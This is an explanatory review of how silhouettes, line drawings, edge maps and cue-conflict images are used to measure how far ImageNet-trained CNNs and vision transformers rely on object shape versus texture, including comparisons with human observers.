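# Silhouettes, line drawings, shuffled patches and frequency hybrids as tests of shape use in vision models

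## What the test images are and what each can show

To find out how much an object's shape contributes to recognising it, researchers show altered pictures to image classifiers, and often to people as well. An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "oven". Ordinary photographs are of little use for these tests because a cat in a photograph has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, and the right label could come from either. Black silhouettes and line drawings keep an object's shape but drop its surface. Shuffled patches, made by cutting a photograph into squares and putting them back in random order, keep the surface but break up the shape. Frequency hybrids combine the coarse blur of one object with the fine detail of another.

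Most of the classifiers in this literature learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, recount its history. The standard training set holds 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, and in 2012 a network called AlexNet brought the error rate on new images down to 16.4 percent, from 25.8 percent the year before. (An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses.)

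AlexNet is a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of network that slides small filters across the picture in many successive layers. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* that the early layers work on very local regions and each unit deeper in the network draws on a larger area, so the late layers can relate distant parts of an object. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into square tokens and relates them through attention, which lets every token take in information from every other. ViTs have been displacing CNNs since about 2020.

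Training does not specify which features either kind of model should use. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, note that networks can reach high accuracy on ImageNet using shape features or texture features. A good score on ordinary photographs therefore doesn't show which of the two a network used.

### Shape, texture and silhouette

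Researchers define these terms slightly differently. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) define a silhouette as the bounding contour of an object. They define shape more broadly, to include every contour that describes the object's three-dimensional form, even those inside the outline. The hands of a wall clock, for example, are part of its shape but not of its silhouette, which is a disc.

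Global shape is the overall arrangement of an object's contours and parts, while local shape is the short pieces of contour and small parts themselves, however they are arranged. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of iPods and comic books, two ImageNet classes that share a rectangular outline and can be told apart only by the structure inside it.

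Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics are about the same everywhere. Elephant skin qualifies because one patch looks much like the next. A single bottle does not, but a crowd of bottles does, and they used pictures of such crowds as "bottle texture". Each bottle in the crowd still has a neck and shoulders, which are local shape. This overlap has contributed to a dispute, with Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) arguing in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that what looked like a preference for texture may have been dependence on local shape.

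### The cue-conflict experiment

The best-known test of shape use puts shape and texture in conflict using style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface statistics of another. Given a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin, it produces a cat-shaped figure with elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues used 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle, clock, knife and truck. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. The analysis leaves out the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category, because they contain no conflict.

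Four CNNs trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50) labelled the images. The researchers mapped each network's 1,000 labels to the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat". Ten people did the same task in a dark cabin. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern to limit further visual processing, and the person then had a second and a half to click one of 16 icons. The researchers told the participants there was no right or wrong answer.

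Among the answers that matched one of the two categories, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1 percent of the time, VGG-16 17.2 percent, GoogLeNet 31.2 percent and AlexNet 42.9 percent. These figures are values of shape bias:

shape bias = S / (S + T)

Shape bias is S/(S + T), where S is the number of images that received the shape label and T the number that received the texture label. The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue. Suppose a network labels 200 conflict images and gives the shape for 30, the texture for 90 and something else for 80. Its shape bias is 30/120, or 25 percent, although only 15 percent of its answers were shape answers. If damage to the network then changed 60 of the 90 texture answers to answers that match neither cue, its shape bias would rise to 30/60, or 50 percent, with the number of shape answers still at 30.

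Real figures are close to the invented ones. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a ResNet-50 at 11.7 percent shape answers and 48.4 percent texture answers. Its shape bias is therefore 19.5 percent, and about 40 percent of its answers fit neither cue. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, point out that a model could reach a perfect shape bias by mislabelling every image that it would otherwise have labelled by texture. The ratio also doesn't show how often a model recognises anything at all. Kim and colleagues observe that 8 percent shape and 2 percent texture gives the same score as 80 and 20. They found that CNNs average only 4 percent shape answers and 21 percent texture answers on cue-conflict images when they can choose from the whole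 ImageNet label list, compared with 20 and 30 percent when they are limited to a preselected set of classes.

Both Burgert and colleagues and *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) raise the possibility that the icons on the response screen, which showed the outlines of objects, nudged human participants towards shape. But when Geirhos and colleagues told another group to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category, that group still showed a substantial shape bias, which seems hard to explain by the icons alone.

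For the networks, the problem is that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* reports that shape bias rose in every model as the background texture became weaker. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut the texture out along the object's silhouette and left the surroundings white. The CNNs then showed a less pronounced texture bias, though the researchers considered these pictures harder to interpret. The gap between people and the four CNNs probably remains despite these objections, but its size depends on how the pictures are made.

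### The single-cue images

Geirhos and colleagues also built a plainer set of pictures from 160 colour photographs, ten per category, each showing one object on a white background. They converted these to greyscale, silhouettes and edge maps. For the edge maps, they blurred each picture slightly and ran the Canny edge detector, an algorithm that marks places where brightness changes sharply. For the silhouettes, they traced the objects with software and then checked every picture themselves, because filling in a silhouette correctly requires knowing what the object is: a car wheel should be solid black, but a doughnut should not. They also added 48 texture images, three per category, showing patches of skin or fur for animals and crowds of the same object for most man-made things. Nobody took part in more than one experiment, so no one could recognise a silhouette from having seen the photograph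 earlier.

The researchers kept an object photograph or texture image only if all four networks labelled it correctly, and replaced any that failed. They did this for the cue-conflict experiment, because a texture that a network cannot label by itself would be useless for making a conflict image.

The networks' near-perfect scores on the colour photographs and texture images follow from the selection rule, so they are not evidence of how well these networks handle textures in general. Networks other than the original four don't have this advantage. The set is also small, with ten objects per category, so one changed answer moves a category's score by ten percentage points.

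The check was also stricter for textures than for shapes. The networks had to recognise each texture on its own, but they had to recognise each object only in a full colour photograph, which shows texture as well as shape. They did much worse than people on the silhouettes and edge maps, so some conflict images may combine a texture that the network is known to recognise with a shape that it does not.

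### Enough, needed or preferred

The test images address three questions that are easy to confuse. Silhouettes, line drawings and texture patches test whether one cue is enough, for example whether a network can name an object from its outline alone. Shuffled or smoothed photographs measure how much accuracy the network loses when a cue is missing and the rest of the photograph remains. The result is usually reported as retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals, so a network that falls from 90 to 72 percent retains 0.8. Cue-conflict images and hybrids test which cue prevails when two of them point to different objects.

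A made-up classifier shows how the results can diverge. It adds up points for each category from shape, texture and colour, and gives a reliable label only when the leading category has at least 4 points. Otherwise it guesses. In Model A, shape is worth 2 points, texture 3 and colour 2. Model B is the same except that shape is worth 4.

| Picture | Cues for "cat" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
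| Colour photograph of a cat | shape, texture, colour | 7 points: cat | 9 points: cat |
| Black silhouette | shape | 2 points: guess | 4 points: cat |
| Grey close-up of the fur | texture | 3 points: guess | 3 points: guess |
| Photograph with the texture smoothed away | shape, colour | 4 points: cat | 6 points: cat |
| Photograph with the parts scrambled | texture, colour | 5 points: cat | 5 points: cat |
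| Cat shape, elephant texture and colour | shape | cat 2, elephant 5: elephant | cat 4, elephant 5: elephant |

On silhouettes, Model A seems not to use shape. On smoothed photographs, it seems not to need texture, its heaviest cue, because shape and colour together still reach 4 points. On conflict images, it follows texture every time. These results don't contradict each other, because the same few numbers produce all of them. Model B's strongest cue is shape, and it recognises every silhouette, but its shape bias is zero because colour comes along with the texture in the conflict images, and the two together outweigh shape.

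Burgert and colleagues argue that the texture half of a cue-conflict image also carries colour and bits of local shape, and that a network can follow one cue over another because it is more salient, even if it is no more predictive. Baker and colleagues had earlier described a related "latency problem", in which a network may have captured shape information that doesn't affect its answers because stronger cues determine the label. Similarly, Hermann and colleagues could extract more shape information from a CNN's late layers than its answers reflected. A low shape bias is therefore poor evidence that a network cannot use shape.

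Removal has the opposite weakness. If a model can use either of two cues, removing one at a time can make each look unnecessary, as in both invented models. Removal is also never complete. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture and shuffling leaves some shape.

### Unfamiliar pictures

The photographs used to train a network probably include very few solid black cats on white. This mismatch between training and test images, called distribution shift, makes the results of every test that alters the image harder to interpret. If a network mislabels a silhouette, it may be unable to use outlines, or the flat black area may produce filter responses that no photograph ever produced. Geirhos and colleagues raised this objection to their own silhouette and edge results, so they turned to style transfer, which produces images with more natural statistics. Style transfer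 seems to have only partly solved the problem, since Hermann and colleagues found that 40 percent of answers matched neither the shape nor the texture.

Wichmann and Geirhos describe a level of visual noise at which people still named 50 to 60 percent of objects correctly while the CNNs were essentially at chance, which is 6.25 percent with 16 categories. After training on noisy images, the networks did better than people on them, so the images had contained enough information to identify the objects. Training on a range of other distortions did not help with this noise. A silhouette score near chance could also reflect a network's difficulty with an unfamiliar kind of image.

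People have seen shadows, road signs and cartoons all their lives, and this experience may explain part of any advantage they have over models on line drawings. Models also differ in how much their training has exposed them to such images. Wichmann and Geirhos report that networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human accuracy across 17 sets of unusual or distorted pictures. Training sets that large may well include drawings and logos, in which case silhouettes would be much more familiar to those networks than to one trained only on ImageNet.

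Success on these images is easier to interpret than failure. A network that names silhouettes correctly has used the outline, since the picture contains little else. A failure may be due to the missing cue or to the oddness of the picture. Researchers need a way to separate the two, such as testing another alteration that looks just as odd but keeps the cue. This control is especially important for shuffled photographs, because the cuts between squares add straight edges that aren't part of the object.

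## Silhouettes: recognition from the outer boundary

Researchers make a silhouette by separating an object from its surroundings and filling it with one tone, usually black on white. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, started with coloured drawings of everyday objects and removed everything inside the outline. Baker and colleagues collected ready-made silhouettes of drawings from the internet, while Geirhos and colleagues traced theirs from photographs. A drawing usually has a simpler outline than a photograph and shows the object from a typical side, which probably makes its silhouette easier for people to recognise, though not necessarily for a network trained on photographs.

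The fill removes colour, shading, surface texture and every contour inside the object, and the white background removes the scene. Losing the scene alone can hurt a network. Baker and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks classified photographs better than chance after researchers had removed the object. How much shape survives depends on the view. A mug seen from the side keeps its handle, but with the handle pointing at the viewer it becomes a rounded block that could be a tin can.

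### Accuracy on plain silhouettes

Kubilius and colleagues took 61 objects from a set of 260 drawings widely used in psychology and prepared each one in colour, in greyscale and as a silhouette. Thirty people, ten for each version, saw each picture for a tenth of a second and picked a name from a list of 657. Three CNNs (CaffeNet, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) each gave a single best guess, which counted as correct only if it matched the object's name exactly.

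The networks scored 80 to 90 percent on the coloured drawings, about 15 points lower in greyscale, and about 30 points lower still on silhouettes. Their silhouette score was therefore roughly 40 percent, a retained accuracy of about one half. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 labels would be right one time in 1,000, so the networks were clearly getting some information from the outline.

People did better than the networks on silhouettes, but they still named considerably fewer silhouettes than coloured drawings, which they named almost perfectly. This doesn't fit the remark by Baker and colleagues that removing colour and inner detail leaves human performance largely unaffected. Silhouettes that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the networks. Some of the networks' mistakes were reasonable, such as "grasshopper" for a bee, and others were baffling, such as "whistle" for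 a lion. Kubilius and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned abstract representations of shape.

Geirhos and colleagues found a larger gap between people and networks on their silhouettes, although their four CNNs had recognised all the same objects in colour photographs. Those photographs had white backgrounds, so the lack of background scenery cannot explain the networks' errors. The ten people who labelled the silhouettes answered only slightly more slowly than the group that saw the colour photographs (a median of 0.86 seconds against 0.77).

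Baker and colleagues tested VGG-19 and AlexNet on 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of man-made objects. The correct label was among VGG-19's top five guesses for 20 silhouettes and among AlexNet's for 15. VGG-19's first guess was correct for 12 silhouettes, or 30 percent, somewhat below the figure Kubilius and colleagues reported on a similar measure.

Fill colour made a large difference. The number of silhouettes recognised fell from 20 with black figures to 7 with white figures on black and 9 with red figures on white. The network recognised the cannon in black but not in red, when its five best guesses included "fire engine". Baker and colleagues suggest that black works best because training photographs include backlit objects, which look almost like silhouettes, and because more objects in the training set are black than white or red. Whatever the reason, a uniform fill is itself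 a surface cue, so a silhouette score partly measures how a network responds to solid black. It would be better to test several fills.

### Silhouettes with a borrowed surface

Baker and colleagues also filled the same 40 silhouettes with the surface of another object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, a camel with zebra stripes and an otter with a speedometer. These cue-conflict images were made without style transfer, and their texture stops at the object's edge.

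VGG-19 gave the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's label in 23 of the 40 images. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about four times in ten, so this is hardly evidence of any overall preference. There is much stronger evidence that the preference depends on the kind of object. The shape label had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals, and chance alone would produce so wide a gap about once in a thousand such samples.

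For most of the images, VGG-19 gave neither the shape label nor the texture label a high probability. Its first guess matched the shape five times and the texture four times, and the correct shape label ranked 209th of 1,000 on average. For an aeroplane filled with otter fur, its best guesses were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". Comparing the two probabilities therefore often means comparing two tiny numbers. Applying the shape-bias formula to the first guesses instead gives 5/9, or 56 percent, but this is based on only nine images.

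Both figures are far from the 17.2 percent shape bias that Geirhos and colleagues measured on style-transfer images for VGG-16, a slightly shallower network of the same family. Among other differences between the experiments, Baker and colleagues let the network choose among all 1,000 labels instead of 16 categories. They also do not report checking that it recognised the textures, so some of these may have been weak cues.

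The area the texture covers probably matters more. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, took the style-transfer images of Geirhos and colleagues and painted everything outside the object's silhouette white. They then tested an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The last column below is the product of the other two, which is the share of all images that received the shape label.

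| Change to the image | Shape bias | Answers matching shape or texture | Shape answers among all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14% |
| Surroundings painted white | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44% |
| Surroundings white, object at half size | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50% |
| Surroundings white, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38% |

Painting out the surroundings tripled the number of shape answers. The share of answers that matched either cue hardly changed, so the increase reflects a shift in which cue the network's answers matched. In the last row, shape bias is at its highest, but the network gave fewer shape answers than at half size because it recognised less overall.

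Wolff and Wolff explain the effect of size by geometry. Doubling an object's width doubles the length of its outline but quadruples its surface area, so a large figure has proportionally more texture. When they trained a smaller network on simple artificial images with coloured, shaped and textured patches, its preference depended on the number of pixels each cue occupied, regardless of the type of cue. The nearly even split in Baker and colleagues' filled silhouettes is about what one would expect from this explanation. However, it doesn't account for the difference between networks and people, who nearly always chose the shape even when texture covered the whole picture.

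Glass figurines are another way to give an object the wrong surface. Baker and colleagues collected photographs of 20 of them, half animals and half man-made objects, all easy for people to name. Neither AlexNet nor VGG-19 ranked the right label first for any of the 20. VGG-19 ranked it in the top five for two, a shark and a grand piano, and AlexNet for none. For 15 of the figurines, VGG-19 gave the right label a probability below 0.1 percent, which is what each label would get if the probability were spread evenly over all 1,000. The grand piano result may have been a fluke, because VGG-19 failed on all five other glass pianos the researchers tried.

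Glass figurines still have a distinctive texture, though, and ImageNet includes goblets, vases and water jugs, which were among the networks' common wrong answers. Reflections also add edges inside the figure. The experiment is better read as a second cue-conflict test, in which the networks strongly favored surface appearance over shape, than as a test of whether they could use shape.

### Rearranged parts and serrated edges

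VGG-19 recognised roughly half of the plain silhouettes, and Baker and colleagues wanted to know what it had used to do so. They noticed that small pieces of contour could explain many of its errors. For a bear outlined mostly in straight segments, its guesses included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but look nothing like a bear. It labelled an electric guitar "shovel" or "hatchet". The researchers proposed that the network relied on local shape, such as the curve of a handle, rather than on how the pieces fit together.

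They tested this with six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version they cut up each object and rearranged its parts, which destroyed the global shape but kept most of the local contour. In the other they kept the global shape but gave the whole outline a sawtooth edge. Ten students saw the rearranged objects, mixed with 24 intact silhouettes of other things, for one second each and wrote down what they saw. The students then repeated the task without a time limit. Ten other students did the same with the serrated objects.

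| Silhouettes | People, one second | People, no time limit | VGG-19, right label in its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 97% | 95% | 6 of 6 |
| Parts rearranged | 28% | 37% | 5 of 6 |
| Edge serrated | 92% | 97% | 0 of 6 |

(The running text of the paper gives 23 percent for rearranged parts at one second, but the scores it lists for the six objects average 28, the figure in its abstract. The human scores for intact silhouettes come from the 24 other objects in the experiment with rearranged parts.)

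People and the network show opposite patterns. VGG-19 misclassified only one rearranged object, labeling the shirt a "sweatshirt". The probability it gave the correct label was on average 2.26 times higher for intact silhouettes than for rearranged ones. Serration had a much larger effect, as that probability was 59 times higher for intact silhouettes than for serrated ones.

The result with rearranged parts is the more informative of the two, because the network succeeded even though the global shape was gone. For these objects, local shape was enough. The human scores need a little care, because people may recognise an object's parts without being willing to call it by its name. One participant wrote of seeing pieces of a broken guitar in the rearranged violin, and all the participants pointed out that the scrambled objects weren't real examples of their categories. VGG-19 can't give that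 kind of answer, because it must spread its probability over 1,000 whole objects.

The failure on serrated edges has more than one possible explanation. A sawtooth border removes the smooth local contour, but it also adds a fine, regular pattern that camels don't have. VGG-19 often answered with poodles, curly-coated retrievers and Scotch terriers, which suggests that the teeth acted as evidence for curly fur. If so, this new cue may have overridden the network's other cues, including global shape. Baker and colleagues describe this latency problem themselves, and their experiment doesn't fully avoid it.

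### Does the choice of silhouettes limit the conclusion?

All six objects were silhouettes that VGG-19 already recognised. Some selection of this kind is unavoidable, because there is no point in rearranging a silhouette the network cannot name. But if the network relies on local contour, the silhouettes it recognises will be those with distinctive local parts, such as the claw of a hammer, and these are the most likely to survive rearrangement. Five of the six are man-made objects, the group on which VGG-19 had done better all along. The test therefore shows only how VGG-19 recognised the silhouettes it got right.

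The sample is also very small and comes from one network. Five successes out of six are compatible with any true rate from about 36 percent upwards. The evidence supports the claim that VGG-19 did not need global shape for the silhouettes it could label, but not Baker and colleagues' broader conclusion that CNNs trained to recognise objects "do not appear to represent global shape at all".

*Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape* (Baker and Elder, 2022) fills some of these gaps. It used animal silhouettes, so the advantage of man-made objects doesn't arise. It compared the originals with a variant that preserves the local features but disrupts the configuration, meaning how an animal's parts relate to one another.

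*MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026), a collection of image sets for testing networks on 30 findings from psychology, includes a version of this test that reflects the top part of a silhouette left to right and leaves the bottom part as it was. A reflected head still has its ears and muzzle, but it faces the wrong way for the body. Biscione and colleagues report that this greatly reduces human performance and typically leaves that of networks largely unchanged. Reflection alters the object less than cutting it into pieces does, and the same pattern under both changes makes it less likely that the original result depended on something peculiar to its six pictures.

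Any closed outline is a sum of slow undulations, which carry its overall form, and rapid ones, which carry its small bumps and corners. The conference abstract *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase* reports that people are much more sensitive than networks to the slow undulations.

Another experiment avoids the selection problem by training networks on the shapes in question. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study that trained AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 to tell squares from circles, then showed them squares with sides made of small curved pieces. The networks consistently classified these as circles, and they classified circles made of small corners as squares. Either global shape or local curvature could have separated the training images, and the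 networks' classifications matched the local curvature.

### Proposed causes

When people see an outline, their visual system decides which side is the object and which is the background, a process called figure-ground assignment, and treats the contour as belonging to the object. Baker and colleagues point out that CNNs have no obvious way to do this. The networks probably treat an object's outer boundary like any other contour, such as the edge of a stripe, a shadow or a reflection.

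This would explain why VGG-19 recognised half of the black silhouettes and almost none of the figurines, since the only contours in a silhouette are the ones that define the shape. It would also predict poor results for outline drawings, whose interiors look the same as the background. When the researchers traced the outlines of the same 40 silhouettes, VGG-19's top five labels included the right one for only three.

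The 2023 study tested a related ability. Each picture contained one closed figure, some loose pieces of contour and a dot, and the network had to classify the dot as inside or outside the figure. Retraining only the last layer of a network trained on ImageNet left accuracy at chance, which suggests that ordinary training had not produced a usable representation of enclosure. Retraining all the layers raised accuracy to 74 percent, and to about 66 percent on new kinds of shape, but follow-up tests indicated that the network still was not using enclosure. People learned the rule from a few examples and easily applied it to new shapes.

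Vision transformers may be different. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests them with probes, small classifiers that read a property out of a model's internal activity, in this case whether a part of the picture belongs to the figure or the ground. It applies the probes, without further training, to artificial pictures that isolate one cue at a time. In one set, a random shape has background on every side. The shape covers 8 to 25 percent of the picture in half the cases and 50 to 60 percent in the other half, so a rule such as "the smaller region is the object" fails. Other sets use convexity, symmetry or parallel edges. The results suggest that several of the transformers have a general, shape-based way of separating figure from ground. They don't show whether those models also use it to label objects, because a probe can find information that has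 no influence on the label.

The poor results on animals have several possible explanations. One that Baker and colleagues consider is that man-made objects vary so much in surface (a sofa can have any upholstery) that training reduces the weight of texture for them, while leopard fur is always much the same. Another is that animals bend, so a cat's outline changes with every pose and a network gains little from learning it, whereas a hammer has much the same shape in most photographs. A third is that man-made objects have distinctive local parts, while the legs and backs of different mammals look alike in close-up and differ only in their proportions.

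The plain silhouettes are evidence against the first of these as a full explanation. They contain no misleading texture, and VGG-19 still did better on man-made objects (13 of 20 against 7 of 20). A difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in nine, so it would not be convincing without the filled silhouettes. Pose and local parts are harder to separate with these data because each object appeared in a single view. Testing the same animal in several poses, some common in the training photographs and some rare, would help. If pose is the cause, accuracy should be good for the common poses.

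### Transformers and larger training sets

The networks in most of these experiments date from 2012 to 2015. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models on 17 sets of unusual images. One set was the 160 silhouettes from the original cue-conflict study, with the human answers. The models included 24 standard CNNs, five vision transformers, eight networks trained on images without labels, and CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with their captions.

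Training on more images helped more than any change of architecture. Transformers trained on about one million images already beat standard CNNs on average across the 17 sets, and training on 14 million images improved them further. The best, a large transformer called ViT-L, exceeded the human average. Ordinary CNNs trained on 14 million to 940 million images did better than a smaller transformer trained on one million. Training without labels made almost no difference.

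These averages are only a loose guide to performance on silhouettes, which make up one of the 17 sets. Twelve of the others are photographs degraded in some measured way, such as by noise, blur or low contrast. A model could beat the human average by handling noise very well and still do worse than people on silhouettes. The improvement still weakens any general claim that networks cannot handle unfamiliar pictures.

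Accuracy also hides whether a model finds the same pictures easy as people do. The benchmark measures this with error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A person and a model agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each gets 80 percent of the silhouettes right. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the pictures. If they agree on 84 percent, error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across the 17 sets, the models agreed closely with one another and much less with people, even when they were as accurate as people. More training data narrowed this gap on some sets but not all.

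VGG-19 succeeded with rearranged parts, so a high score on plain silhouettes would not show which part of the outline a model had used. Finding out requires disrupting the arrangement too. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) used a different test of part arrangement, on which transformers trained without labels or on images paired with text scored highest.

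## Line drawings and edge maps: recognition from contours

A silhouette shows an object's outline but no detail inside it. A line drawing can show that detail, but it leaves the object unfilled, so only a thin stroke separates the white interior from the white background. The missing fill hardly affects people's recognition, but CNNs trained on photographs handle it very badly.

### Outlines, artists' drawings and edge maps

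An outline is the boundary of a silhouette drawn as a line, so it contains the same shape information as the silhouette. An artist's drawing also has lines inside the boundary, which the artist chooses. An edge map has inner lines too, but a program places them wherever the brightness of a photograph changes sharply.

An artist drawing a leopard from a photograph will draw the line where a front leg overlaps the belly, even if the two are the same shade, and may leave out most of the spots. An edge detector marks the spots but misses the line between leg and belly when their shades match. *Photo-Sketching* (2019), a paper on generating contour drawings from photographs, describes traditional edge detectors as capturing high-frequency signals (fine detail) without any understanding of the image.

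Artists' drawings also vary a lot. Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022), in *From photos to sketches*, had a professional artist draw 42 objects twice. The "drawings" are detailed, and their contours follow the photographs closely. The "sketches" have fewer lines and distort the contours and the size of some features. Even a careful drawing can carry some texture, since a few strokes can suggest an animal's fur.

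### How the Canny detector works

Geirhos and colleagues made their edge maps with the Canny detector, a four-step method from the 1980s that is still a common default.

1. **Smoothing.** The program replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights follow a bell curve, and the width of the curve sets how much detail disappears.
2. **Gradient.** At each pixel it estimates how fast brightness changes from left to right (Gx) and from top to bottom (Gy). The strength of the edge is √(Gx² + Gy²), so changes of 30 and 40 give a strength of 50. The ratio of the two gives the direction in which brightness changes fastest, which is straight across the edge.
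3. **Thinning.** Smoothing turns a sharp edge into a ridge several pixels wide. The program keeps a pixel only if it is stronger than its neighbours on either side, going across the edge. If the strengths across a ridge are 10, 40, 70, 40 and 10, only the 70 survives, and the line is one pixel wide.
4. **Two thresholds.** Pixels above the upper threshold stay and pixels below the lower one go. A pixel between the two stays only if an unbroken chain of surviving pixels connects it to one above the upper threshold.

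Suppose the thresholds are 80 and 30, and the photograph shows a grey tabby on a grey sofa. The edge between the cat's back and a white wall has a strength of 100, so the detector keeps it. Along the belly the strength falls to 40, but the detector keeps this edge too because it continues the line of the back. The tail lies on a cushion of nearly the same grey, and its edge has a strength of 15, so the detector drops it but keeps the dark stripes on the cat's side, which have a strength of 90.

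The steps that produce an edge map cannot distinguish an object's boundary from a marking on its surface. Smoothing removes only texture finer than the blur, so the map contains both shape and coarse texture.

Geirhos and colleagues blurred their 224-pixel-wide images with a Gaussian filter (standard deviation two pixels), and the edge detector then smoothed them again. They let the software set the detector's thresholds. This processing would remove most fur and wood grain, but a tabby's stripes or the keys of a keyboard could remain. The images had white backgrounds, so the edge maps did not include background objects such as sofas and cushions.

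### How well people recognise line drawings

In the experiment usually cited for human performance, Biederman and Ju (1988) found that people recognised briefly shown objects about as quickly and accurately from simple line drawings as from colour photographs. Newer data support the accuracy finding. Singer and colleagues asked 480 people online to type a one-word name for each picture, with each person seeing only photographs, only drawings or only sketches. People correctly named 97 percent of the photographs, 96 percent of the drawings and 90 percent of the sketches. The similarity between drawings and photographs seems to extend to whole scenes. Engeser, Ajith and colleagues (2025) report in *Characterizing internal models of the visual environment* that people recognise line drawings of scenes with virtually the same efficiency as photographs.

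Lines may drive the early visual areas of the brain much as the edges in a photograph do, in which case recognizing a drawing needs no extra processing. Alternatively, a drawing may be too abstract for mechanisms tuned to natural images, so the brain needs extra processing to recognize it.

Singer, Cichy and Hebart (2023), in *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition*, recorded brain activity with fMRI, which shows where activity occurs, and MEG, which shows when, while participants looked at 48 objects as photographs, detailed drawings and sketches. They then trained a program to identify from the recordings which object a person was seeing. Information about the object emerged about equally fast for all three kinds of picture, and in overlapping brain regions, although the signal was weaker for the more abstract ones. A program trained on responses to one kind of picture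 also worked on responses to the others, from early stages of processing onward.

This supports the view that the brain needs no extra processing for drawings. However, the researchers showed participants all the pictures beforehand to make sure they could recognise them, so the recordings reflect how the brain handles drawings whose meaning the viewer already knows.

Practice is unlikely to fully explain the human advantage. The participants were adults who had seen drawings all their lives, but the same paper cites earlier evidence that people can recognise line drawings without having seen one before, and that infants can do so within months of birth.

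### Outlines and edge maps shown to CNNs

Baker and colleagues collected 40 outlines from the internet, half of animals and half of man-made objects. Human observers easily recognized all of them, even when they were mixed with photographs. Neither AlexNet nor VGG-19 ranked the correct label first for any outline. VGG-19 ranked it in the top five for two outlines and AlexNet for one. The two outlines were a beer bottle and a coffee mug, for which "wine bottle" and "cup" counted as correct. VGG-19 ranked "sunglass" first for the mug. On average, the correct label ranked 328th of 1,000.

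The wrong answers were repetitive. "Envelope" was VGG-19's first or second choice for 14 of the 40 outlines and among its top five for 19. "Corkscrew" was among the top five for 15. An envelope is a white surface with thin dark lines on it, so the answer fits the surface of the drawings reasonably well. Other wrong answers included "hook", "safety pin" and "syringe", which suggests that the network sometimes responded to the line as if it were the object.

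Baker and colleagues also checked whether the outlines had any effect on the probabilities. For each outline, they compared the probability of the correct label with the average for the other 19 labels in its group, either animals or man-made objects. The correct label was more probable than that average for 22 of the 40 outlines, which they treat as chance. That may be too harsh, because such probabilities tend to be very uneven. If one label gets 5 percent and 19 others get 0.01 percent each, then 19 of the 20 are below the average of the rest. A label picked at random would beat the average much less than half the time, so 22 out of 40 may reflect a trace of shape information, though one far too weak to affect the answers.

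Edge maps include the inner lines that silhouettes lack, but in experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, the four CNNs fell even further behind people on edge maps than on silhouettes.

People seem, if anything, to have found the edge maps easier than the silhouettes. Their median response time for edge maps was 0.79 seconds, shorter than for silhouettes and close to that for the original photographs. Each group had only five or ten people, so differences this small may be due to chance. Still, we would expect edge maps to be easier than silhouettes if seeing the inner contours helps people more than losing the fill hurts them.

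### Why silhouettes are easier than lines for CNNs

VGG-19 recognised 20 of Baker and colleagues' silhouettes but only three of their traced outlines, although the objects, views and boundaries were the same. The network had learned enough about shape to name the filled figures, so something about lines must have kept it from using what it had learned.

One likely reason is the form of the edge. Where an object meets its background in a photograph, brightness or colour usually changes once, say from dark fur to light grass. A silhouette's boundary is also a single step. A drawn line is two steps, from white to black and then, a few pixels later, back to white. In photographs, this pattern is more typical of wires, cracks and lettering than of the boundaries of animals. Filters learned from photographs probably respond to it differently than to a single step.

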